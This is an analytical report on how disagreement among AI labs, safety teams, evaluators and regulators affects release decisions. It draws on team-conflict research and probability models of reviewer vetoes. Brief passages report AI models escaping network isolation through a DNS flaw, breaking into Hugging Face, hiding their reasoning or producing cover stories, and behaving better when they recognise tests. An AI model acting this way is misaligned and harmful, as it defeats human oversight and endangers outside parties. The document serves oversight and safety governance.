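# Disagreement among AI Labs, Safety Teams and Regulators, and Its Effect on Safety

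## Who disagrees, about what, and who decides

Labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, must repeatedly decide whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or sell. Their executives and safety staff, outside testers and governments often disagree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described one such dispute in November 2026, while it was still open. Both labs had built models far more powerful than those on sale, and according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep the models for internal use, some wanted to stop training new ones, and others thought the control problems could be fixed. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."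 Employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that new safety requirements could slow releases.

Mills relies on unnamed sources and does not tie the dispute to a specific model, so the article cannot show how many employees share the worry or what the tests found. But holding a model back is a real option, since OpenAI had already withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September for falling short of its safety bar (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

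### The parties and their powers

Executives make most of these decisions. Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The document is an example of a safety framework, a lab's published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's framework includes a High level, at which the company commits not to deploy a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At its Critical level, safeguards must also work during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release the model. Other labs have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR,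 a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development, testing schedules and some form of oversight among the features they share.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework may be out of date. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That November, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. This wording doesn't require the group to see every decision, though a blog post can be looser than the rules behind it.

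Staff below the executives can stop work themselves in one narrow situation. OpenAI expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). This power applies only to a single run or test and doesn't extend to whether the lab should sell the model.

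| Party | What it sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Test results, safety advice, finances, plans for the next model | A training run, internal use or a release |
| Research and product teams | The model in daily work; what customers ask for | Their own piece of the work |
| Safety staff | Tests, monitoring alerts, parts of the training process | A single run or test, where the lab's rules allow it |
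| Board | What executives and advisers bring to it | In principle, any decision by the executives |
| Other labs | A rival's released models and public reports | Only their own work |
| Evaluators | Whatever access the lab grants | Nothing |
| Regulators | What the law obliges a lab to report, and what they can demand | A release, where a statute gives them that power |

Evaluators, the outside bodies that test a model or a lab's safeguards, have recently gained more access to labs. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) for work inside the company. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that give them access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding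 is unfavourable. Anthropic has promised METR the kind of access an employee has, except to the designs of its models, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

Labs write much of what regulators see. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. Under the European rules, OpenAI reconsiders at least every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. OpenAI keeps this legal document separate from its own safety framework, which it notes may define catastrophic risk differently. A lab and a regulator can therefore both interpret a test result correctly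 and still classify the model differently.

### Where the decisions fall

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment (use by OpenAI employees), and again before external deployment. Incidents at any stage force further decisions.

The first decision is whether to start a training run. In August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial, error and reward. It first used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards, Help Net Security reported. Outsiders know about the hold because OpenAI announced it. A lab that starts such a run on schedule has little reason to announce it and some commercial reasons to keep it private.

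Labs can deploy a model internally long before any customer uses it. Employees may connect it to the wider internet and to the company's chat channels, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's account. Legal duties only partly cover this stage, and the strongest models may never leave it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. (The abstract's figure of 17 of 25 is for a broader statement that also covers use by governments.) The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would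 help competitors. In 10 interviews, researchers argued that scarce computing power would be more valuable in the lab's own research than in serving customers. One participant called internal-only deployment "a big risk factor, because there's just less information." The sample is small, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

Release is the only one of these decisions that outsiders can count on seeing, and they rarely see the argument that led to it. They don't learn about a model the lab holds back unless the lab or someone inside it discloses it.

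The fourth decision point is the response to an incident, when there can be only minutes to decide. On 20 September 2026 a model in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's configuration of DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. It bypassed its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. The company has also built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. An incident is harder to keep quiet when it has an outside victim, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without an outside victim, the public and legislators depend on the lab or a leak to learn what happened. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that after Mills's article appeared, the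 US congressman Greg Casar said Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees".

### Four things to disagree about

People who oppose a release may be objecting to quite different things.

Labs, safety teams and regulators may dispute the facts about how capable a model is, or how far it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Part of the evidence is the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The value of this evidence depends on how well it lets people see what the model is doing and why, which is called monitorability. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves the plan out. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or produce a cover story. If they are right, factual disputes will get harder to settle as models improve, because both optimists and pessimists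 will lose this evidence.

People who agree that a model has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing serious harm can still disagree about whether that risk is acceptable and the model should be sold. They can also disagree about who has to prove what. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if models prove unsafe, but he treated present fears as a distraction and not a reason to regulate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. On that view, someone has to show that a model is dangerous. A safety case instead requires the developer to show, through a structured argument backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would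 struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

People who agree that the safeguards are inadequate today may still disagree about whether three more months would fix them and what the delay would cost. In Help Net Security, OpenAI reported significant expense and delay from securing its research systems, and estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A startup founder interviewed by Field and colleagues thought that researchers underrate the financial pressure on labs, saying that "Holding a model back is expensive" and that labs must keep showing investors growing revenue.

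The question of authority is who may settle the other three questions. OpenAI has written that whether to let AI systems improve themselves without human involvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. At the White House, technology executives promised to "self-police". These positions can be compatible in principle, but in practice they give the decision to different people, and more testing will not settle who should make it.

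### How to tell one kind of dispute from another

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analyze such arguments in more detail. They collected what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI risk between April 2018 and March 2026, and split each argument into a conclusion and its premises. A premise may be factual (what is true now), predictive (what will happen), causal (what leads to what), definitional (what counts as what) or evaluative (what is good or bad).

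Two language models performed each step separately, and a third compared their results with the source and made the final decision. The models paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments on the same topic and checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for the conflicting premises and marked a conflict as a root if it did not depend on another conflict.

In the debate about existential risk, the danger that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity, causal claims made up 28.6% of the premises but 40.1% of the roots of disagreement, and forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.7% of the roots. Factual claims made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the roots. Evaluations made up 11.1% of the roots. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether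 AI will advance gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, and whether good AI systems could contain a rogue one. In the debate about AI companions, values and definitions were roots more often than expected, but the sample is small and neither difference is statistically significant.

Two doctoral students examined 200 arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries written by language models, and these were the same thirty summaries used in an earlier, less successful round. The students checked only the extraction, not the sorting of disagreements into types. The sorting is supported only by agreement among models, which can make the same mistakes. On existential risk, both models, working separately, found the conflict in 74.2% of cases, and when they did, they agreed on its type 84.6% of the time. The percentages are also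 weak evidence about labs, because podcast guests talking about AI in general are a poor substitute for a committee reviewing one model's test results.

The distinction is still useful because it indicates what might end a dispute. An experiment can narrow a causal disagreement, such as whether a monitor would catch a model that is trying to escape. Whether a model has reached the Critical level is partly a question of definition, so more tests may not resolve a disagreement between reviewers who read the threshold differently. Evaluative disputes need negotiation or someone with the authority to decide.

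The scheme has no separate category for disagreement about whether a test is good enough evidence to act on. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this, and put the few such cases under evaluation. Such disagreement may well be the most common kind in labs' release decisions.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality is how well a decision used the evidence available at the time, regardless of what happened afterwards. A safety outcome is the harm that a decision led to or prevented. Decision quality is a less reliable guide to safety outcomes than one might expect.

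Suppose two labs had the same hidden DNS flaw as in the September escape at OpenAI. A careful lab spends weeks having its strongest models attack the isolation, finds nothing and starts training. Its model then finds the flaw by chance and gets out. A hasty lab skips the attack tests to save time, and its model never happens to try that route. Only the careful lab has an incident to explain, although it decided well and the hasty lab decided badly.

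Such reversals require bad luck, but it is common for neither lab to have an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful lab's run carries a 1% chance of escape and the hasty lab's a 20% chance. If the two runs are independent, the chance that neither model escapes is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%, and in those cases someone who counts incidents will rate the two labs equal. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's escape does not prove that its decision to start the run was careless. Judging that requires knowing what the company had tested and what its reviewers knew at the time, and outsiders seldom see either.

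## What research on conflict in groups has found

Outcomes are a poor guide to how well a lab decided, so it would help to know whether people decide better when they argue first. Psychologists have studied this in teams for decades, usually by asking members how much they disagree and comparing the answers with the team's profits, a supervisor's rating or, in a few studies, the quality of the team's decisions. Most were ordinary teams, such as management teams, bank departments and groups of business students.

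### Four kinds of conflict

Researchers classify conflict by what people are fighting about. Task conflict is disagreement about the content of the work, for example whether a test shows that a model hid its reasoning. Relationship conflict is personal friction, as when a safety researcher and a product manager can't stand each other. Process conflict is disagreement about how to do the work and who does which part, such as which team runs the tests and how many weeks it gets. Status conflict is a contest over rank and influence in the group.

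For years, textbooks taught that task conflict helps a group and relationship conflict hurts it. De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, sets out the reasoning. People who disagree about the task examine each other's ideas more critically and are less likely to settle on the first answer that everyone can accept. People who dislike each other become anxious and hostile, and spend time quarrelling instead of working. But task conflict may also hurt a group, because arguing takes attention away from the problem and people often hear criticism of an idea as criticism of their competence.

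A dispute over a release can involve all four kinds of conflict. Suppose safety staff ask for three more weeks of testing because they think the existing results are ambiguous. If product staff disagree about the results, that is task conflict. If they reply that the safety team should not set the schedule, that is process conflict. If the safety team loses this argument several times, its members may start to fight about their standing in the company, which is status conflict, or come to resent their colleagues, which is relationship conflict.

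### How to read a pooled correlation

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to 1. At zero, you can't predict how well a team performs from how much it argues, at least if the relationship is a straight line. The correlations in this field are small. If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of −.23 means that a team with more conflict than the median has about a 43% chance of performing better than the median, instead of 50%. At −.09 the chance is 47%, and at −.38 it is 38%.

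A meta-analysis combines the correlations from many studies into one average, giving larger samples more weight. Researchers then correct the average for unreliable measurement, because a noisy questionnaire makes a real relationship look weaker than it is. In its simplest form the correction is:

ρ = r / √(reliability of the conflict measure × reliability of the performance measure)

*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, by Yuan, Yin and Sun, is the largest meta-analysis of team conflict. The average correlation between task conflict and performance was −.06 before correcting for measurement error. With typical reliabilities of .57 for conflict and .88 for performance, the standard correction gives −.06 / √(.57 × .88), or about −.085. Yuan and colleagues used a more elaborate procedure and got −.09.

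Two intervals accompany such an average. The 95% confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the average. The 80% credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies between settings, and should contain the correlation for about eight in ten of them. The credibility interval matters more when asking about a particular organisation, because argument can help some teams and harm others even when the average is near zero.

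### Three meta-analyses, three averages

The first large test of the textbook view that task conflict helps teams contradicted it. In *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction*, De Dreu and Weingart (2003) found that task conflict was correlated with worse performance (−.23, across 25 samples and 1,726 teams), about as strongly as relationship conflict was (−.22). They also found that conflict was more harmful in complex work, such as making decisions, than in routine production. This suggests that conflict could be especially harmful in safety reviews, which are not routine work.

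Nine years later, de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn pooled 116 studies of 8,880 groups, in the article on which de Wit's thesis chapter is based. The correlation between task conflict and performance was now close to zero (−.01), while relationship conflict (−.16) and process conflict (−.15) were still associated with worse performance. When they restricted the analysis to studies available in 2003, they found the earlier pattern again, so the change came from the newer studies rather than from different coding. The new analysis included 23 studies of decision-making teams, up from only five in the 2003 analysis.

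De Wit also reports that the correlation between task conflict and performance was .09 among top management teams, against −.21 for teams lower in the organisation. The confidence interval for the top teams runs from −.01 to .18, so the evidence that task conflict helps executives is weaker than the evidence that it hurts other teams. Task conflict also looked better in studies that measured decision quality or financial results than in those that used overall ratings of performance. De Wit suspects that people who have just had an unpleasant argument give their team low marks for everything, which would make task conflict look more harmful to the team's work than it is.

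Yuan and colleagues then collected 268 samples, from studies they found up to January 2023, and the average for task conflict turned negative again.

| Kind of conflict | Samples | Average correlation with performance | 80% credibility interval | Settings with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 211 | −.09 | −.48 to .30 | 38% |
| Relationship | 204 | −.28 | −.61 to .05 | 14% |
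| Process | 40 | −.33 | −.61 to −.04 | 7% |
| Status | 15 | −.38 | −.61 to −.15 | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the averages and spreads that Yuan and colleagues published, and assumes that the true correlations follow a bell curve. On that assumption, task conflict is associated with better performance in nearly four out of ten settings, even though the average correlation is negative. The average therefore cannot show whether a particular lab's safety committee argues too much or too little.

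The figures for process conflict are more useful to a lab, because quarrels about who does what are associated with good results in few settings. A lab can settle some of those questions before a contested test result arrives. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its safety advisers, so people could argue about whether a review is due when they should be arguing about the model. The evidence here is more limited, though, with 40 samples for process conflict and 15 for status conflict.

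Decision quality is the measure closest to what a release committee produces, but only 8 of the 211 samples on task conflict measured it. The average correlation between task conflict and decision quality in those samples was .19, with a confidence interval from −.29 to .67, which allows for anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. No study in the collection compared process conflict with decision quality. Across 99 samples, the correlation between task conflict and general team effectiveness, meaning how well a team met its goals, was −.21.

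### What makes task conflict more or less harmful

All three meta-analyses find that task conflict looks worse for performance in studies where it goes together with relationship conflict. The regression by Yuan and colleagues predicts a correlation of about .07 between task conflict and performance where the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, and about −.29 where they almost always occur together (a correlation of .9). The .07 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so keeping an argument impersonal seems to prevent harm more clearly than it produces a benefit.

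Disagreement about the work is also difficult to keep impersonal. In their *Online Appendix*, Yuan and colleagues report average correlations between the kinds of conflict that range from .49 to .79. Part of the overlap may come from the questionnaires. The most common one uses the words "conflicts" and "disagreements", which people may apply only to discussions that went badly. Studies that instead asked about debates and discussions found a weaker link between task and relationship conflict. They also found a more favorable link between task conflict and performance, but that difference was no longer significant when Yuan and colleagues repeated the analysis with uncorrected correlations.

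The evidence on other conditions is less consistent. De Dreu and Weingart found that conflict was most harmful in complex work, de Wit found no reliable difference between types of task, and Yuan and colleagues found the most harm in production and service work. In Yuan's regression, the correlation for task conflict was −.34 in production and service teams and about −.05 in decision-making teams. Yuan and colleagues also compared top management teams with other teams and found a difference in the same direction as de Wit's, but it was small and not statistically significant, so de Wit's result is little reassurance for executives.

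The correlation between task conflict and performance was more negative when team members rated their own performance and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. For studies that measured performance later, the regression estimate was only −.03. Of these two effects, only that of self-rating remained after the analysis controlled for other differences between studies. A team that has just failed may well remember its discussions as more hostile than they were.

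Argument can damage trust and commitment as well as performance. In de Wit's data, task conflict correlated −.45 with trust and −.31 with members' commitment to the group, both much stronger than its correlation with performance. The same people often answered both sets of questions, which can inflate such figures. If the figures are roughly right, safety staff who win an argument about one model may have a harder time getting others to listen about the next.

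### How teams argue

Two teams can disagree to the same extent but handle it very differently. *Moving Beyond Relationship and Task Conflict* (DeChurch, Mesmer-Magnus and Doty, 2013) therefore separates how much conflict team members perceive from what they do about it. It pools 45 studies covering 3,218 teams and compares four ways of handling a disagreement.

Suppose a test suggests that a model behaves better when it recognises an evaluation. The safety lead thinks this rules out a release, and the product lead thinks it is an artefact of the test. DeChurch and colleagues would call it collaborating if the two looked for an answer both accept, competing if each defended a position until one gave in, and avoiding if they left the matter off the agenda. Their fourth category, openness, means that the group encourages people to state opposing views directly, whether or not they are looking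 for a joint solution.

DeChurch and colleagues found that teams tended to perform better when members handled conflict openly (a correlation of .33) or collaboratively (.31), and worse when they avoided it (−.17) or competed (−.23). The amount of task and relationship conflict explained only 3% of the variation in performance between teams, and adding collaborating, avoiding and competing explained another 13%. When the researchers entered these three behaviours into the analysis first, the behaviours explained 15%, and the amount of conflict added less than 2%.

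All four relationships are stronger than the average for task conflict in the two more recent meta-analyses (−.01 and −.09), though only those for openness and collaborating are stronger than De Dreu and Weingart's −.23. But a team's performance may also affect how it handles conflict. Members may find it easier to be open when the team is succeeding, and may start to compete over whom to blame when it is struggling. DeChurch and colleagues also built their statistical model from correlations in different sets of studies, including de Wit's, so the numbers don't all come from the same teams.

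The result is also hard to apply to safety because the questionnaires measured collaborating by asking about finding a solution acceptable to the whole team. Seeking such a solution is a good habit when several options are good enough. But if a model is too dangerous to release, a solution acceptable to the product team may be a limited release with weak safeguards, and the safety team would do better to compete. The evidence for openness is easier to apply, because people can object openly without agreeing to a compromise.

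### When only a few people see the conflict

Averages can also hide who perceives the disagreement. In a team of five, one person may think there is a serious dispute while the other four think everyone agrees. In *Skewed Task Conflicts in Teams*, Sinha, Janardhanan and colleagues call this positively skewed task conflict. It differs from open dissent because the majority may not know that anyone disagrees.

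For their first study, Sinha and colleagues randomly assigned 571 postgraduates at an Indian business school to 120 teams of four or five. Each team ran a simulated company, discussing strategy face to face and submitting decisions in 160-minute rounds. In the third round, the students rated the task conflict in their team. Teams with more positively skewed ratings tended to have higher cumulative profits at the end of that round, with a correlation of .29. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for the average level of conflict, how widely the ratings varied and the team's earlier profit.

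Sinha and colleagues also asked students about each teammate separately. In strongly skewed teams, the person who saw conflict reported disagreements with teammates who mostly did not report disagreeing with that person. The researchers think such people raise their views tactfully because they are outnumbered, and that the relaxed majority is then willing to listen. Questionnaires alone can't show whether the person tactfully persuaded the others or raised an objection that nobody noticed.

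The second study covered 41 existing work groups in the Dutch offices of a multinational financial corporation. Supervisors did not rate groups with skewed conflict any higher overall. But members of these groups reported more open communication, and supervisors gave higher ratings to groups that communicated more openly. The indirect effect through open communication was .19, with a confidence interval from .02 to .51. The direct effect was −.17, which roughly cancelled the indirect effect, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

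A lab is much like a skewed team when a few safety researchers are worried and almost everyone else is not. But the worried student was in a team of four or five and took part in every decision, while a safety researcher may be several levels below the people who decide and may not be in the meeting. The student teams were also trying to maximise profit. A safety objection usually costs money in the short run, so a result about profit is weak evidence that such an objection would prevail.

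Another limit of the skewness score is that it reflects the shape of the ratings but not the size of the gap between them. If four members rate the conflict 1 on a five-point scale, the score is 1.5 whether the fifth rates it 2 or 5. Sinha and colleagues adjusted for the spread of the ratings, but they did not test whether a mild worry and an alarming one have different effects, a distinction that is crucial for a safety team.

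### Experiments on dissent

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect because researchers control what each person knows and whom they meet. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. Each member received only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining what its members knew. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

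Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that started out divided found the best candidate more often, even when no member had preferred that candidate at first, and more often still when one member had. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. Divided groups did better mainly because they discussed the information more intensively.

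Information can be divided in the same way at a lab without anyone designing it. Suppose a researcher has seen signs that a model recognises tests, a security engineer has noticed odd network requests, and a product manager knows that customers plan to give the model access to their servers. Each fact may seem manageable alone. If all three come to the meeting in favour of release, they may never mention what they know. Someone who objects for a mistaken reason, such as a fear that the model will help with bioweapons, could still start a discussion that brings out these facts.

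A wrong objection can therefore improve a decision, and a lab that judges its safety staff only by how often their warnings come true will undervalue them. But the benefit depends on someone in the group having the missing information. If none of the lab's tests can detect a hidden problem in the model, longer discussion will not reveal it. The task in the experiment also had a correct answer, which a dispute about how much risk is acceptable may not have.

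A group can secure dissent by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group whatever the advocate personally believes. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with several versions of a devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any version of the role. In related work, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

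A lab that assigns someone to argue against each release should therefore not expect the same effect as from a colleague who sincerely objects. People can discount an argument when they know the speaker would have made it about any model. However, Nemeth and colleagues measured the thinking that dissent provoked, not whether it helped anyone avoid a disaster. A lab must also compare the devil's advocate with the dissent it would otherwise get. If employees are afraid to object, there may be none, and an assigned critic at least has permission to speak.

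### From ordinary teams to AI labs

Most of this evidence is correlational, and correlations between conflict and outcomes are harder to interpret for a lab than for a sales team, because people will argue more about a model with ambiguous test results, and such a model is also more likely to be dangerous. The most disputed models could therefore cause the most harm even if argument made each decision safer.

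The studies also did not measure the kind of harm that labs worry about. Suppose a committee reviews 20 models, one of which would cause a serious accident. Its members argue at length about all of them, delay each release by a month and stop the dangerous one. A supervisor rating the committee's effectiveness will see 20 delays but not the accident it prevented, and may rate it lower than a committee that approved everything on time. Task conflict has its most negative relationship with effectiveness, but this is weak evidence that arguing makes a lab less safe. It isn't evidence that arguing makes a lab safer either, because the studies contain almost no information about rare accidents.

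The teams in this research had a shared task and usually a shared employer. Yuan and colleagues warn against applying their results at other levels, even to pairs of people. Many of the important disputes about AI are between departments or organisations that have different goals by design. Personal friction may well make an evaluator's work harder, but an evaluator anxious to stay on good terms with a lab may soften a finding. A regulator that contests a release has an authority that no member of a student team has over the others. Correlations from inside teams therefore can't show how much friction between a lab and its overseers is too much.

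## How a second judgement changes the errors in a release decision

Simple probability can show what a lab gains and loses by giving its critics power, although studies of teams can't show how much power to give them. A lab can err by releasing an unsafe model (a miss) or by blocking or delaying a safe one (a false stop). Most rules that reduce one error increase the other, so people who disagree about who may object are often disagreeing about which error is worse.

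### When blocking is the better choice

Let p be the probability that a model is unsafe, H the harm from a miss and D the cost of a false stop. Releasing the model has an expected cost of pH. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)D, because blocking is a mistake only if the model is safe. Blocking is therefore better when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to:

p > D / (D + H)

Suppose two executives read the same test results and both put p at 2%. One thinks a false stop is a hundredth as bad as a miss, so her threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and she blocks the model. The other thinks a false stop is a twentieth as bad, so his threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%, and he releases it. They disagree about the ratio of D to H, and more testing cannot settle that.

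A test could still end their argument about this model, but only by moving p below 1% or above 4.8%. Suppose a weak test raises an alarm for 60% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones. An alarm would raise p to about 3% and an all-clear would lower it to about 1.3%, so the executives would still disagree. A stronger test that raises an alarm for 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones would move p to 14% after an alarm or to less than 0.5% after an all-clear. The executives would then agree about what to do, but they would still disagree about the ratio and could reach opposite decisions on the next borderline model.

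Doctors face a similar choice when they don't know whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A further test is worth doing only if the probability is between them, because outside that range the doctor should do the same thing whatever the result. If the stronger test above were free and immediate, the cautious executive should want it when p is between about 0.1% and 4.3%, and her colleague when p is between about 0.6% and 18%. Any cost or delay narrows both ranges. At 2%, both should ask for the test, even though they disagree about what to do without it.

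### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a lab considers releasing 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. Each reviewer catches 80% of the unsafe models and wrongly objects to 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. A single reviewer would miss 20 unsafe models and wrongly stop 90 safe ones.

If the lab adds a second reviewer and lets either one veto a release, an unsafe model gets through only when both miss it. That happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so there are 4 misses. But either reviewer can also wrongly block a safe model, so false stops rise to 171. If the lab instead blocks a model only when both reviewers object, false stops fall to 9 and misses rise to 36.

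Compared with a single reviewer, the veto prevents 16 misses and adds 81 false stops, or about five false stops for each miss it prevents. Both executives should support the veto, because one considers a miss as bad as 20 false stops and the more cautious one considers it as bad as 100. But if only 20 of the 1,000 models were unsafe, the veto would add about 28 false stops for each miss it prevented, and only the cautious executive should still support it. People who disagree about whether safety staff should have a veto may therefore partly disagree about how common unsafe models are.

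The veto would also make the reviewers look bad, because 171 of the 267 models they stopped (64%) would be safe. An executive who later learned this might conclude that the reviewers were too nervous, but they would still be worth listening to, because their veto would have cut misses from 20 to 4.

### Approval structures

Economists have studied such rules in general. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, consider a committee of n people that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. If each member approves with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the committee accepts is:

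Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j)

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. In the example, q is 0.2 for an unsafe model and 0.9 for a safe one. The formula gives the two-reviewer results above and extends them to three reviewers.

| What it takes to stop a release | Misses, out of 100 unsafe models | False stops, out of 900 safe models |
|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 20 | 90 |
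| Either of two reviewers objects | 4 | 171 |
| Both of two reviewers object | 36 | 9 |
| Any of three reviewers objects | 0.8 | 244 |
| At least two of three reviewers object | 10.4 | 25 |
| All three reviewers object | 48.8 | 0.9 |

Majority voting among three reviewers produces fewer errors of both types than a single reviewer does, but it requires three times as many reviews. Sah and Stiglitz point out that if reviews were free, an organisation could eliminate its errors altogether, so the cost of reviewing is central to their analysis. For a lab, reviews also take up scarce experts' time and can delay the release.

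Sah and Stiglitz also work out how many approvals a committee should require. Two conditions favour requiring at least a majority: the expected loss from the bad projects under consideration exceeds the expected gain from the good ones, and reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. Both conditions hold here for either executive, but the two executives should still choose different rules for a panel of three. If a miss is as bad as 100 false stops, the harm from errors equals 324 false stops when any reviewer can block a release, and 1,065 under majority voting. If a miss is as bad as 20 false stops, the harm is slightly lower under majority voting, at 233 false stops compared with 260 when any reviewer can block.

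The order of the reviews affects how many are needed but not the errors. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a higher level looks at a project only if the lower level has approved it. A lab that ran the two-person veto this way would need 830 second reviews instead of 1,000, because the first reviewer would have stopped 170 models. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so the second reviewer sees only the 170 models that the first rejected. This is much like a right of appeal for product teams, but it produces 36 misses instead of 4.

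OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations, so it fits neither structure. How much its judgement reduces errors depends on how executives use it. If they always follow their own first impression, they make the same errors they would have made without the group.

### Shared error

So far we have assumed that reviewers make mistakes independently, but two people who read the same test report won't. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the report will mislead them both. A shared error is a mistake that two reviewers both make because they share data, methods or incentives.

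Suppose the two reviewers judge identically in half of all cases and independently in the rest. The pair misses 20% of unsafe models when they judge identically, the same as one reviewer alone, and 4% when they judge independently, for an average of 12%. Misses under the veto rule therefore rise from 4 to 12, halving the veto's benefit. False stops fall from 171 to about 131 because the reviewers now more often raise the same false alarms.

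Adding more reviewers would barely help. If each new reviewer also judged the same way in that half of cases, a third reviewer would reduce misses from 12 to 10.4, and adding more could never bring them below 10. But if the lab kept two reviewers and halved the share of cases in which they judge identically, misses would fall to 8. Reviewers' independence therefore matters at least as much as their number. A lab may prevent more misses by giving its second reviewer a different test than by asking a dozen more people to read the first report.

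Engineers face the same limit with backup equipment. In a NASA presentation, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) notes that no amount of backup can make total failure less likely than a single event that disables every unit. These common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, and where they are significant, adding more than two or three identical units usually makes little difference. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, and avoiding shared control, power or location. For a lab, the equivalent might be a second set of tests, written by people who haven't seen the first, and a reviewer who doesn't report to the executive in charge of the release. Who pays the reviewer may matter too, as researchers have found with auditors.

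The one-tenth figure comes from hardware and may be far too low for people. Reviewers in the same lab often have the same training, use the same tools and depend on the same company for their income. Even for hardware, the benefit of backups is hard to predict. In *When failure is an option*, Downer (2009) argues that aviation regulators' reliance on redundancy leads to imperfect predictions of its effects in practice.

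To measure shared error, a lab needs cases where it already knows the answer, such as a model in which it has deliberately planted a fault. Counting how often reviewers agree isn't enough, because accurate reviewers also agree often. In the example, independent reviewers would agree on about 81% of models, and reviewers who judge identically in half of cases would agree on about 90%. But two independent reviewers who were each right 95% of the time would also agree on about 90%.

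### When any one lab can go ahead alone

A veto inside one lab doesn't bind the others. If several labs can build similar models, a release by any one of them exposes the public to the danger. The industry can therefore work like a polyarchy even if each lab is run like a hierarchy.

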